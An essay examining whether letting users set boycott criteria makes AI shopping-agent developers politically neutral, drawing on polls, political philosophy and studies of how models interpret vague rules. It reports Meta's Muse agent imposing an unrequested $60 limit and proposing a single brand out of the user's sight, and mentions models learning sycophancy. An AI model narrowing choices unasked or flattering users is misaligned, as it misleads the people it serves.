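# Whether letting users set their own boycott criteria makes the developers of shopping agents politically neutral

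## What a boycott setting in a shopping agent does

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for, compares and buys goods on a person's instructions. Someone who wants running shoes, for example, describes them and gives a budget. The agent searches retailers' sites, proposes a pair and, with permission, pays for it. A boycott setting lets users enter their views about which companies deserve their money once, so that the agent leaves certain companies out of every later search. Part of the setting's appeal to developers is political. Americans argue about companies much as they argue about political parties, and a developer that lets each user decide which companies to avoid seems to stay out of the argument.

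### Shopping agents in late 2026

Bain, a consultancy, describes agentic AI as combining memory, reasoning and tool use to act with partial or full autonomy during a purchase. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* noted that the 2026 holiday season was the first in which assistants that could complete a purchase, including payment, were widely available to consumers. The most popular is probably Muse, which Meta launched in September and which passed 10 million downloads by the end of November. In a trial described in Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), reporters gave Muse $200, a delivery date and five fictional relatives to buy for. It asked about the recipients, made suggestions and asked for approval before buying. It bought five things, including a pillow from Lowe's for $32.64 and a pair of Nike sneakers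 from Dick's Sporting Goods for $68. OpenAI and Anthropic have rival products, called Dots and Claude Duet, and OpenAI has also launched a wallet that lets ChatGPT pay at retailers' checkouts. These systems still make many mistakes, and several large retailers, including Amazon, block outside agents.

Shopping agents handle very little buying so far. Bain puts their share at 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*; etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026) gives the same figure. The research firm eMarketer forecast that agents would complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). The software company Salesforce found that 8% of American shoppers were using agents for purchases, according to Reuters. In China, a different company found that 39% had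 done so at least once.

Much larger published figures mostly include purchases that AI only influences. Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion, about a fifth, of the $357 billion in worldwide online sales during the week through Cyber Monday, according to Digiday. Bain's forecast that agentic commerce will make up 15% to 25% of American online retail by 2030 includes transactions that an agent only initiates or influences (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). "Influence" can be defined broadly, and companies that sell retail software have no reason to define it narrowly. But the wider count is arguably the relevant one for a boycott setting, because a company left off an agent's shortlist loses a possible sale whether the agent or the person makes the final purchase.

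Mostly the person does. YouGov asked about holiday shopping in 2026 and found 9% of shoppers comfortable with letting AI put items in their basket, 5% with letting it buy after asking for approval, and 4% with letting it buy without asking, according to Coupons in the News' *Shoppers Are Skeptical About Letting AI Do Their Spending And Saving*. Other pollsters get other levels:

- PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* has 6% who would let an agent make a purchase on its own.
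- Gartner (2026), with a sample of 322 Americans, found that willingness to let AI make purchase decisions reached at most 11%, in cheap categories such as household supplies.
- Okta, a company that sells login software, found 31% "very or rather likely" to let an agent complete a purchase without review, a figure that Digiday reports.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 31%. The wording probably explains much of it, since it is easier to call oneself rather likely to skip a review some day than to feel comfortable about a robot buying the Christmas presents. People accept help with searching and comparing far more readily than they hand over payment, and this ordering is more reliable than any single percentage. So in 2026 a person usually looks at the product the agent proposes, but may not see the products it left out.

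### How many people boycott, and who they are

A consumer boycott is a refusal to buy from a company, or to buy a certain product, in protest at something the company does or stands for. Some boycotters want to force a change, while others mainly want to register a complaint. In a Harris Poll of March 2025, summarised in Ta Nea's *Το 20% των Αμερικανών υποστηρίζει το μποϊκοτάζ των επιχειρήσεων* (2025), 53% of boycotters said they were boycotting to show companies the economic power of consumers, and 49% to express dissatisfaction with current government policies. So people sometimes boycott a company to protest against a government.

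Boycotting is common, at least by people's own account. Numerator, a market-research firm, found that 38% of American consumers had taken part in a boycott in the past year and that 48% would stop buying from a company whose social or political positions clashed with their own, as giuseppecaprotti.it reports from the trade press. eMarketer's *Consumer boycotts gain traction* reports a similar share from a Kearney Consumer Institute survey, two in five over twelve months. Morning Consult, a polling company, also found 38%, according to MediaPost's *Butter, Books And Boycotts*, but it asked whether people had boycotted a brand for social reasons. Ipsos' *It's not easy to boycott, even if you want to* gives a figure of 26% for boycotting in a given month.

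It is harder to say whether boycotting has grown. Taralej's *Гласуване с портфейл* compares Numerator's 38% with 25% in 2017. Engage for Good describes an Ipsos survey that also found 25%, but it asked about the previous three months. If the 2017 figure comes from that survey, the comparison is between a full year and three months, so it doesn't show a trend.

Boycotters come from both political camps, though not evenly. Axios' *Shoppers are avoiding certain brands over politics* (2025) reported that in early 2025, 45% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans told Harris they would stop shopping at a company whose political views they disagreed with. The gap was wider in the March poll, which asked about boycotts then in the news: 49% of Democrats were taking part or meant to, against 29% of conservatives. Morning Consult's *Boycott Risk 2026* (2026) finds that both ends of the spectrum are over-represented.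 Of boycotters, 14% call themselves very liberal, against 8% of all adults, and 13% call themselves very conservative, against 11%; moderates are under-represented. The imbalance may well depend on who governs and which companies are in the news, so developers should not assume it is constant. But the people who switch on a boycott setting will probably not be a political cross-section of shoppers.

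Boycotters would have a practical reason to switch on the setting. Of the Americans in the Ipsos survey who had boycotted, 61% said that they had cut back but that stopping altogether would be impossible, 30% could not find an alternative that fitted their values better, and 27% could not afford the alternatives. An agent can keep looking for a cheaper alternative after a shopper would tire of searching, though it cannot create one.

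### From a sentence to a purchase

The controls that reporters describe in the shopping agents of 2026 mostly concern money. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. According to etailment's *Walmart lässt KI-Agenten einkaufen*, Walmart creates an agent profile in the customer's account when Muse puts a first item in the basket, and the customer sets a limit for that profile. Neither this article nor the Reuters report mentions a dedicated setting for companies to avoid, though some products may have one. Users can still tell Muse in ordinary words that they object to a company, just as the reporters told it their budget and deadline.

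Such an instruction would add something that agents do not otherwise seem to weigh much. Olivia and Justine Moore of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, working with a start-up called The Prompting Company, put four agents through 11,307 runs in October and November 2026. The agents chose mainly by price and ratings, etailment reports, and where two retailers asked the same price they picked the one with better return terms in 86% of tests. (Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and The Prompting Company helps businesses to show up in AI answers.)

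To make a user's objection last beyond one conversation, a developer would store it in a **boycott profile**, the user's set of rules for which companies the agent should avoid. Each rule is a **criterion**. There are six steps between the user stating an objection and a parcel being delivered. The last column of the table assumes an agent that works roughly as Muse did for Reuters, starting with a conversation and ending with a proposal.

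| Step | What happens | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user types what to avoid, or picks it from a list | Yes |
| Criterion | The system turns the words into a rule that it can check | Only if the product shows its reading to the user |
| Company data | The system looks up what companies have done, in a rating, a register or the news | Rarely |
| Threshold | The system compares the evidence with the level at which a company counts as meeting the criterion | Rarely |
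| Exclusion list | The system collects the names of the companies that it will not buy from | Only if the product has a page for it |
| Substitute product | The agent proposes the best item from the companies that remain | Yes, but without the items it dropped |

Each company gets a score for each criterion, based on how strongly the data show that it does what the criterion describes. The **threshold** is the score at which the company counts as meeting the criterion. A company goes on the **exclusion list** if it reaches the threshold for at least one criterion in the user's profile. The agent then ranks the other companies' products as it otherwise would, by price, ratings and whatever else the user asked for.

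A developer doesn't have to build these steps as separate parts. A language model can read the instruction and judge each company on the spot, with no stored list and no visible score. The model still drops a company at some threshold of evidence, but nobody wrote that threshold down, and it may change from day to day.

The Reuters trial includes a small, nonpolitical example of what an agent can do out of the user's sight. When the reporters asked for athletic shoes, Muse set a $60 limit to stay within the overall budget and then suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after the reporters prompted it to raise the shoe budget, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. The reporters hadn't asked Muse to set the limit or to suggest only one brand, and a user who simply approved the Skechers would have had no sign that it had done either.

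A **residual choice** is a decision that the developer still makes after giving the user control. The table lists several: how to interpret the user's words, which data to buy and where to set the threshold. The developer makes two more before the user types anything. The **default** is what the agent does for a user who has set nothing, and the **menu** is the set of ready-made causes or criteria that the product offers, including their names, order and grouping.

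### Two users, one sentence

Take two imagined users, Nora and Paul. Each types the same instruction: "avoid companies that discriminate."

Nora means companies that have dropped their diversity programmes, or that lack protections for gay and transgender staff. In the March 2025 Harris Poll, 46% of boycotters gave companies' retreat from diversity, equity and inclusion policies as a reason. Ta Nea reports that Target had ended its hiring goals for marginalised groups, and that Walmart had said it would no longer give priority to suppliers owned by women or minorities. Jamal Bryant, a pastor with a large social media audience, asked his followers to spend nothing at Target during Lent.

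Paul means companies that weigh race or sex in hiring. He considers a hiring goal for one group to be discrimination against everyone outside it, so he would have avoided Target while it had such goals and gone back once it dropped them. Conservative campaigners and the Trump administration have also scrutinised diversity programmes, as eMarketer notes. The same announcement by Target puts it on Nora's exclusion list and takes it off Paul's, though both of them use the word "discriminate" honestly and carefully.

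An invented example with three shoemakers shows how much depends on the hidden steps. A data provider scores each firm from 0 to 100 for how poorly it protects gay and transgender staff. Alder, which has also scrapped its diversity programme, gets 60, Cedar gets 30 and Birch gets 5. Only Birch counts being a woman in an applicant's favour when it hires managers.

Under Nora's meaning, a threshold of 40 excludes Alder, and a threshold of 25 also excludes Cedar, leaving only Birch. Paul's meaning excludes only Birch. Suppose the developer applies Nora's meaning to everyone, with the threshold at 25. When Paul types his sentence, the agent removes Alder and Cedar and proposes a pair of shoes from Birch, the only company he wanted to avoid. He is unlikely to notice, because he sees only a shoe, a price and a button. If the developer had chosen Paul's meaning instead, Nora might have received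 a pair from Alder, and she would have been just as unlikely to notice.

### The claim

The case for user-set criteria is that if users choose, the developer takes no side. A developer that applied its own exclusion list to every customer would be taking a position on the companies it named, and customers who disagreed might resent it. If it instead applies Nora's criteria to Nora's shopping and Paul's to Paul's, it appears only to supply a tool, on the same terms, to people with opposite opinions who make the political judgements themselves. If that is right, the developer is left with only engineering decisions. But the developer still has to decide what "discriminate" means when the user has not spelled it out, whose records count as evidence, and how much evidence is enough. The claim of neutrality holds only if it can make those decisions without favouring either Nora or Paul.

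## Choosing a test of political neutrality

Whether the developer in the shoe example is neutral between Nora and Paul depends on what "neutral" means. It could mean that the developer doesn't intend to favour either of them, that it gives them equally good tools, or that neither side of the argument ends up worse off. A boycott setting can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a developer's claim that its product is neutral is ambiguous until it specifies which standard it means.

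### Aim, treatment and effect

Political philosophers developed these standards for governments, in debating whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their ideas about what makes a life worth living. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten distinguishes three parts of state action: the intention, the policy adopted because of it, and the effects the state can expect the policy to have. A test of neutrality can apply to any of the three.

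A developer meets the test of **neutrality of aim** if it does not intend to favour any political side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes John Rawls's version, which is about states: neutrality may mean that the state does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is someone's overall view of life and of right and wrong.

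Patten thinks this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion the official one. They have no opinion on whether it is true, but they expect citizens to respect the government more if it shares their faith. Their aim of making government more effective favours no religion, yet members of other religions would hardly call the result neutral. Aims are also often mixed and hard for outsiders to identify, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Some philosophers therefore look at the reasons officials give in public, but the legislators in Patten's example could pass that test too by stating their actual reason.

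A policy has **neutrality of effect** if it leaves no side better or worse off. In Patten's version, a policy fails if it makes one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, and no other policy offsets this. Success can mean having more adherents or being easier to live by, a distinction Patten adapts from Joseph Raz. Almost no policy passes this test. If people may choose how to live, dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers, and a fair distribution of income makes expensive tastes harder to satisfy. Patten takes this argument largely from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989). Most defenders of state neutrality mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites Steven Wall's argument that they do so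 too quickly.

Patten's alternative, **neutrality of treatment**, requires the state's policies to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever the results. If a state taxes the goods that one way of life needs at 15% and those that another needs at 25%, it treats them unequally, even if it didn't intend to favor either and nobody changes how they live. In another of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game, so the policy helps softball players far more. It still treats the two sports equally, because both groups have the same right to use the field. For a developer, neutrality of treatment means giving users on every political side equally good terms and tools.

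This standard only works if one can measure what goes into a policy separately from what comes out. Patten's simplest case is a philanthropist who gives two projects equal sums of money, even though one will probably achieve more with it. A boycott setting is harder to assess because "equally good tools" might mean the same text box, the same spending on company data, or the same rate of mistakes.

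### From governments to companies

Patten's reason for wanting a neutral state is fairness. He imagines a local authority that uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility but nothing comparable for other pastimes. People who don't care for lacrosse have to pay for someone else's hobby, and have less left for their own. He adds that this reason does not apply in the same way to individuals, who may promote whatever they think is good.

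A company falls awkwardly between a government and an individual. Unlike a government, it can't tax anyone, and dissatisfied shoppers can delete its app. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. An agent openly built for progressive shoppers, or for members of one church, wouldn't wrong anyone by favoring their views.

But part of the fairness argument still applies. If every user pays the same subscription and the developer spends the money on data about one side's causes, everyone else is subsidising a tool that does little for them. They can leave only if they notice, and Paul, looking at a pair of Birch shoes, has no reason to delete the app. A company that advertises neutrality also gives its customers a reason to expect it, whether or not it owed them neutrality before.

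Fisher and colleagues write that the abstract principles about whether neutrality is possible and desirable also apply to private actors such as AI developers. That seems right about their definitions of neutrality, which make sense for any institution that serves people who disagree. It is less obvious that companies have the same duty to be neutral, but the definitions are enough to check whether a developer's claim of neutrality is true.

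### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral, because every way of handling a political topic involves taking some position. Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Moderates have political views too, they add, and doing nothing favours whoever is already stronger. No one can confirm that a system is neutral, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. AI models also learn from politically slanted data and human ratings, and because their answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular case.

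These arguments apply to some kinds of neutrality more than others. Neutrality of aim is hard to check because intentions can be hidden, and neutrality of effect is hard to check because consequences are uncertain. Slanted data and random variation make it unlikely that Nora and Paul will get exactly equal tools, but some developers can still come much closer to equality than others.

Fisher and colleagues take a similar view. They follow Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways of approximating it. They give each a pass or a fail on utility (whether it helps the user), safety (whether it avoids harm to the user and others), clarity, fairness (whether it treats all viewpoints impartially) and user agency (whether the user stays in control).

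| Approximation | What it means | Fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | The system gives a related answer that sidesteps the question | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The system labels a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
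| Uniform neutrality | The system answers everyone alike | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's overall slant, for example in a "political nutrition label" | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different slants coexist, and users choose among them | Safety, clarity |

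Uniform and reflective neutrality matter most for a boycott setting. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

where M is the system, x is the user's request, and K and L are two sets of background information, such as two users' locations. The same request should get roughly the same answer whoever makes it. Reflective neutrality is

for every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ,

where j is a political leaning. A user with a given leaning gets a system with that leaning. The name comes from therapy, where a therapist may repeat a patient's thought back to stay neutral. Reflective neutrality passes on utility, clarity and user agency. Its weakness, according to Fisher and colleagues, is that a system that mirrors its users may reinforce their biases and show them less of what the other side thinks.

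A setting that boycotts some companies for Nora and others for Paul sounds like reflective neutrality, which is awkward for the developer because the researchers who proposed this approximation rate it as unfair. That rating shouldn't carry too much weight, because it is the researchers' own judgement and their experiment didn't test reflective neutrality. The experiment classified how chatbots such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 answered political questions, and it covered only the four techniques that concern single answers. The worry that users won't encounter opposing views also fits political conversation better than shopping, since Paul can avoid Birch's shoes and still read a good argument for what Birch does.

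A boycott setting doesn't have to be reflective. Suppose Nora types "avoid companies with no written protections for transgender staff", and anyone else who types that sentence gets the same exclusion list. This is uniform neutrality, because the criterion is part of the request, x, and the system ignores everything it knows about the person. If Paul gets different shoes from Nora, it is because he asked for something different.

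A problem arises when K and L type the same criterion but mean different things by it, as they do with "avoid companies that discriminate". A uniform system gives both of them the same list, which is wrong for at least one of them. A reflective system guesses each user's politics, perhaps from their past conversations, and gives each the list that someone with those politics would probably want. The developer has to choose between these approaches, but the choice is much less pressing when a criterion spells out what the user means.

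### One answer that both sides accept

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rival definition called maximum equal approval. An AI system asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would approve of, with the same percentage approving on every side. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. They don't have to agree with it or prefer it to all others.

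Suppose a developer drafts three explanations of how its agent interprets "discriminate". Of the people who think like Nora, 85% say the first draft fairly includes their view, but only 25% of those who think like Paul say it fairly includes theirs. The second draft gets 40% approval from each group, and the third gets 60% from each. Under Stray's rule, the developer would choose the third, although the first has the highest approval from any one group.

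Stray took the idea from Wikipedia, whose policy is to describe disputes so that all the major participants can agree that the text presents their views accurately. He rejects giving different communities different AI systems, partly because this steers people into filter bubbles. He also argues that "the defaults must be right," because no designer can work out the right stance on every controversy in every country, and a system with many users will face thousands or millions of controversial questions that nobody foresaw.

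The definition doesn't specify who the sides are, so somebody has to decide. Stray calls this perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal. He thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups per question, and warns that someone could plant data to make a position look more popular than it is. He hadn't tested the definition on anyone. He illustrated it with three answers by a small Llama model to a question about Gaza, and picked the one he thought surveys would probably favour.

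Maximum equal approval also fits an essay better than it fits an exclusion list, because an essay can include both Nora's view and Paul's, but Alder is either on the list or off it. A developer could sensibly use this definition for the parts of the product that all users share, such as its explanations and the names on its menu, where it is more useful, and user control for the parts that can differ between users.

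### The case for letting users choose

The case for user control begins with respect for disagreement. Nora and Paul have both thought about discrimination and reached opposite conclusions, and the developer has no mandate to decide between them. Philosophers who defend state neutrality argue similarly that reasonable people can be mistaken and that the state shouldn't denigrate their views. Patten bases his version on people's interest in being able to pursue the values they actually hold, whether or not those are the best ones. He thinks this interest is especially strong for religious and moral commitments, so his argument would support giving up Target for Lent more strongly than giving it up over a rude cashier.

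Raz makes the good objection that respecting people isn't the same as respecting the opinions they happen to hold, since they can change their minds when they hear reasons. But this only slightly weakens the argument here, because it supports an agent that tells Nora something she didn't know about Alder before she settles on a criterion, not one that overrides her after she has heard it.

It also matters who chose the boycott criterion. When the agent applies Nora's criterion to her shopping, the boycott is hers, but a developer that applied its own list would be using her money for its own protest. The developer could avoid both by offering no boycott setting, but that isn't neutral in every sense either. The agent would still choose mainly by price and ratings, and anyone who cared about a company's conduct would have to check each purchase by hand. User control looks good compared with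 these alternatives.

Hall, in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* (2025), adds that the choice should be explicit. He is writing about chatbots that give political advice, and he objects to their personalising it without telling the user. He describes a user who asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. The chatbot finds signs in the user's history that they support trans inclusion, and makes the best case against restrictions. The user agrees with all of it, but doesn't know that the chatbot has adopted a perspective, or what it left out. Hall proposes that the chatbot offer a menu of viewpoints and let the user pick one.

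Hall's reason is that AI systems are bad at inferring what people want. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable, and the company promised to rely less on inferred intent. His research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer found that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers and Republicans right-leaning ones, but both liked neutral answers most. A system that mirrors people's politics may therefore not give them what they would choose on reflection.

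Hall also built a rough web app. It first gives a neutral answer, using instructions that he drew from the system prompts of existing chatbots, and then offers the same question to a set of ideological personas. He wrote the personas with help from Anthropic's Claude. He mocked up some alternatives too, including answers side by side and a marketplace where users pick a persona in advance. The prototype shows that such a menu is easy to build, but not that people want it. Hall himself lists as open questions how much engagement a company would lose by asking people to choose, and whether they would end up better informed. A reader also asked where the app's five perspectives had come from, and why there was no "Old School Republican" or "Green". Even an explicit choice, then, is a choice among options that somebody else wrote. (Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes Muse,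 and from a16z crypto.)

His argument also applies to the shoes. Silent personalisation might well give both Nora and Paul the pair they want, but neither would know what the agent had assumed about them, so they couldn't correct it if it was wrong.

### The federal exemption

US federal policy has a similar rule. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and in December the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on how agencies should apply it. The order requires language models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user."

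The rule covers language models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't regulate a shopping agent that a company offers to the public. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though the memorandum encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires the department's purchasing officers to put a clause on the principles into contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase, and a supplier that breaks the clause can lose the contract. For now the department leaves out its management and operating contracts, because it hasn't settled how the policy should apply to research.

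A developer could not claim the exemption for every judgment its agent makes in response to a user's prompt. Paul prompted the agent to avoid companies that discriminate, but he didn't prompt it to use Nora's meaning of the word. For the exemption to apply, that judgment would need to be "readily accessible" to him instead. The memorandum doesn't define the phrase, but a line on the screen showing how the agent had understood him would probably qualify, and an assumption hidden inside the model would not. The ban also covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so it is mainly a test of intent. A developer that had adopted Nora's meaning without thinking about it could comply and still send Paul the wrong shoes.

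### Does the user's choice make the developer neutral?

The user's choice makes little difference by the standard of aim. A developer that wants neither side to win passes with or without a boycott setting. It passes even if it applies Nora's meaning to everyone, as long as its reason is nonpolitical, such as using a cheaper data provider. But a developer that read that Democrats boycott more than Republicans, and added the setting to hurt companies that Democrats dislike, would fail even though all of its users chose freely.

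Treatment is harder to judge. Nora and Paul have the same text box, at the same price, and both can type what they like. If equal tools means only that, the developer passes, as the local authority did with its field. But the field was equally usable for cricket and softball, whereas the same four words get Nora the boycott she wanted and get Paul a pair of Birch shoes. An agent is supposed to carry out instructions, so its accuracy is part of how good a tool it is. By that measure, the developer has treated Nora and Paul unequally, even though both chose their own criteria.

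Although accuracy is a result, testing for it is different from testing for neutrality of effect. An auditor can compare an exclusion list with what the user meant without knowing how many people share the user's politics or whether any company lost a sale. If Paul had spelled out his criterion and the developer had data on it, he might have got as good a tool as Nora did. User control makes equal treatment possible, but whether users get it depends on the choices left to the developer.

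The inference fails most clearly when neutrality is judged by effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent never makes a mistake, and that 300 users share Nora's criterion and 200 share Paul's. Each wants one $80 pair of shoes. Without the setting, Nora's group would have bought from Alder and Paul's from Birch. With it, Alder loses $24,000 and Birch loses $16,000. The developer could equalize the losses only by switching the setting off for 100 users in Nora's group, which would clearly be unequal treatment. Real users are also unlikely to divide evenly, since Democrats were more inclined to boycott in the 2025 Harris polls.

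The result also depends on how many people would have boycotted without an agent. Some of Nora's group would have boycotted Alder anyway, so the setting is responsible only for the increase. The size of each side matters too, because a boycott needs a lot of people to change a company's behaviour. The same tool could therefore give the larger side real leverage while letting the smaller side do little more than follow its conscience.

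A developer can't honestly promise neutrality of effect, because it doesn't control who its users are or how many of them boycott. It can promise neutrality of treatment, and outsiders can check whether it keeps the promise. Neutrality of aim is the least that anyone would expect from a product that calls itself neutral. A builder or auditor can apply all three standards to any residual choice by asking:

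1. Would the developer have made the same decision if it had helped the other side? Nobody can read the developer's mind, but its written reasons and its decisions in similar cases are some evidence.
2. Does the tool work as well for Paul as it does for Nora? The way to find out is to give it matching requests from both sides and compare the mistakes.
3. Once all the users' choices are added up, who gains and who loses, compared with what would have happened without the setting?

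## Interpreting an instruction such as "avoid companies that discriminate"

Once a user has typed a criterion, the developer has to settle what the words mean. Nora and Paul disagree about diversity programmes, but "avoid companies that discriminate" leaves more open than that:

- Against whom? It could be any group, or only groups that employers have historically shut out. The victims could be staff, applicants, customers or suppliers.
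- In what activity? Hiring, customer service, lending and public speech are all candidates. A bank can hire fairly and still lend unfairly.
- By intent or by outcome? Managers may want to exclude people, or they may apply a rule that excludes them without anyone wanting it to.
- Proven or alleged? Many discrimination suits end in a settlement, with no finding either way.
- How recent? Some users would forgive a company for what its managers did in 2009.
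- Do diversity programmes count? They may be a remedy for discrimination, an instance of it, or beside the point.

If each question had only two answers, the sentence would have 2⁶ = 64 readings, though many of them would exclude the same companies.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear boundaries. The question about diversity programmes is mostly one of ambiguity, and the question about how recent is one of vagueness. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of a word's several legitimate meanings, so that people never get to argue about which is right. They accept that models often have to pick, and a model applying a boycott setting certainly does. The developer can change who picks the meaning and whether the user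 finds out.

### Two legal meanings

A developer could look to American employment law for a definition, but it has two. **Disparate treatment** means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion. **Disparate impact** means using a rule that looks neutral but hurts one group disproportionately, without a good enough business reason. The classic disparate impact case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs, which kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and it couldn't show that either requirement had much to do with the work. The Supreme Court held that this broke the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if the company had meant no harm.

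Paul objects that Birch counts being a woman in an applicant's favour, which is a complaint about disparate treatment. The law protects men as well as women, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that people from majority groups don't need stronger evidence of discrimination than anyone else. But in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) the Court let a public employer count a woman's sex as one factor in a promotion, under a plan to correct an imbalance in its workforce. Even a lawyer would need more facts about Birch to judge Paul's complaint, and might doubt that today's Court would decide *Johnson* the same way.

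Nora's complaint about Alder fits neither definition very well. Scrapping a diversity programme, or having no written protections for transgender staff, may make discrimination more likely, but neither by itself means that anyone is treated worse. A developer that adopted the legal meaning for everybody would therefore tend to serve Paul better than Nora. Choosing between the two definitions is also political. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so a developer that counted only intentional discrimination would be siding with the administration, whether or not it meant to.

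### What fills the gaps

If the developer doesn't define discrimination, the language model still applies a definition. That definition comes partly from the model's training text, in which political camps use different words for the same things. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on matched questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The experiment can't show that training text is the cause, but the result is what one would expect if it were. Someone who asks an agent to avoid "companies with DEI hiring" may get a different list from someone who writes "companies with diversity programmes".

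Preference tuning adds a second influence. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers have a model write several answers to a prompt, ask people to rank them, and train the model to produce answers like those that rank well. People tend to rank agreeable answers highly, so models learn to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. The raters also follow guidelines that contain their writers' judgements about which questions have a right answer.

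The developer can then add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words. This seems to have a limited effect on how much a user's politics sway the model. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give five models a political persona. The persona changed the models' political positions, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's politics then shifted them. The researchers didn't test a prompt that asked for neutrality, which might do better.

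The last two influences apply while someone is using the agent. The agent may have the user's past conversations and purchases, and it may search the web and take its definition of discrimination from the first few results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite reporters who found that Grok 4, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts when someone asked about a divisive topic. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which of these influences produced a given answer, because developers disclose only part of the process.

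### Vague rules, inconsistent readings

The closest experiments concern chat replies, trivia questions and political opinions. None involved a shopping agent with a boycott instruction, so applying their results to Nora and Paul takes some extrapolation.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses 56 rules adapted from the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Five open-weight models judged whether replies in real chat logs complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the cases. One of the most disputed rules required a reply to recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and "protection against discrimination", and the five models failed to agree on it more than 85% of the time.

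That number is less alarming than it sounds, because unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge strayed from the usual verdict at random one time in five, they would fail to agree in about two thirds of cases. Many of the chats also probably had nothing to do with discrimination, so a model had to decide whether saying nothing about equality breaks the rule. Still, the result suggests that two developers could use the same wording with different models and get different lists.

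He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of judges that give verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, a unanimous panel scores 0, a four-to-one split 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97. They then told the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies modelled on those of judges, such as sticking to the literal words or following the rule's purpose. On the five most disputed rules, giving the models no strategy produced the highest disagreement, or close to it. Left alone, all five models leaned towards broad readings. If shopping agents do the same, "discriminate" will cover more conduct than many users had in mind, and the exclusion list will be longer.

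*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which different systems applying the same written principles agreed 73% of the time. A developer also can't settle the meaning of "discriminate" by asking a model what the word ordinarily means. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language and found that their answers changed between variants of the same question, while some models gave nearly the same answer whatever the scenario.

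It is also hard to predict how a model will interpret the instruction. Audits often find that language models have left-liberal tendencies, so they might read "discriminate" as Nora does. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an experiment in which models told to be "unbiased" came closer to Paul's idea, consistently ignoring differences between groups even where fairness might require noticing them.

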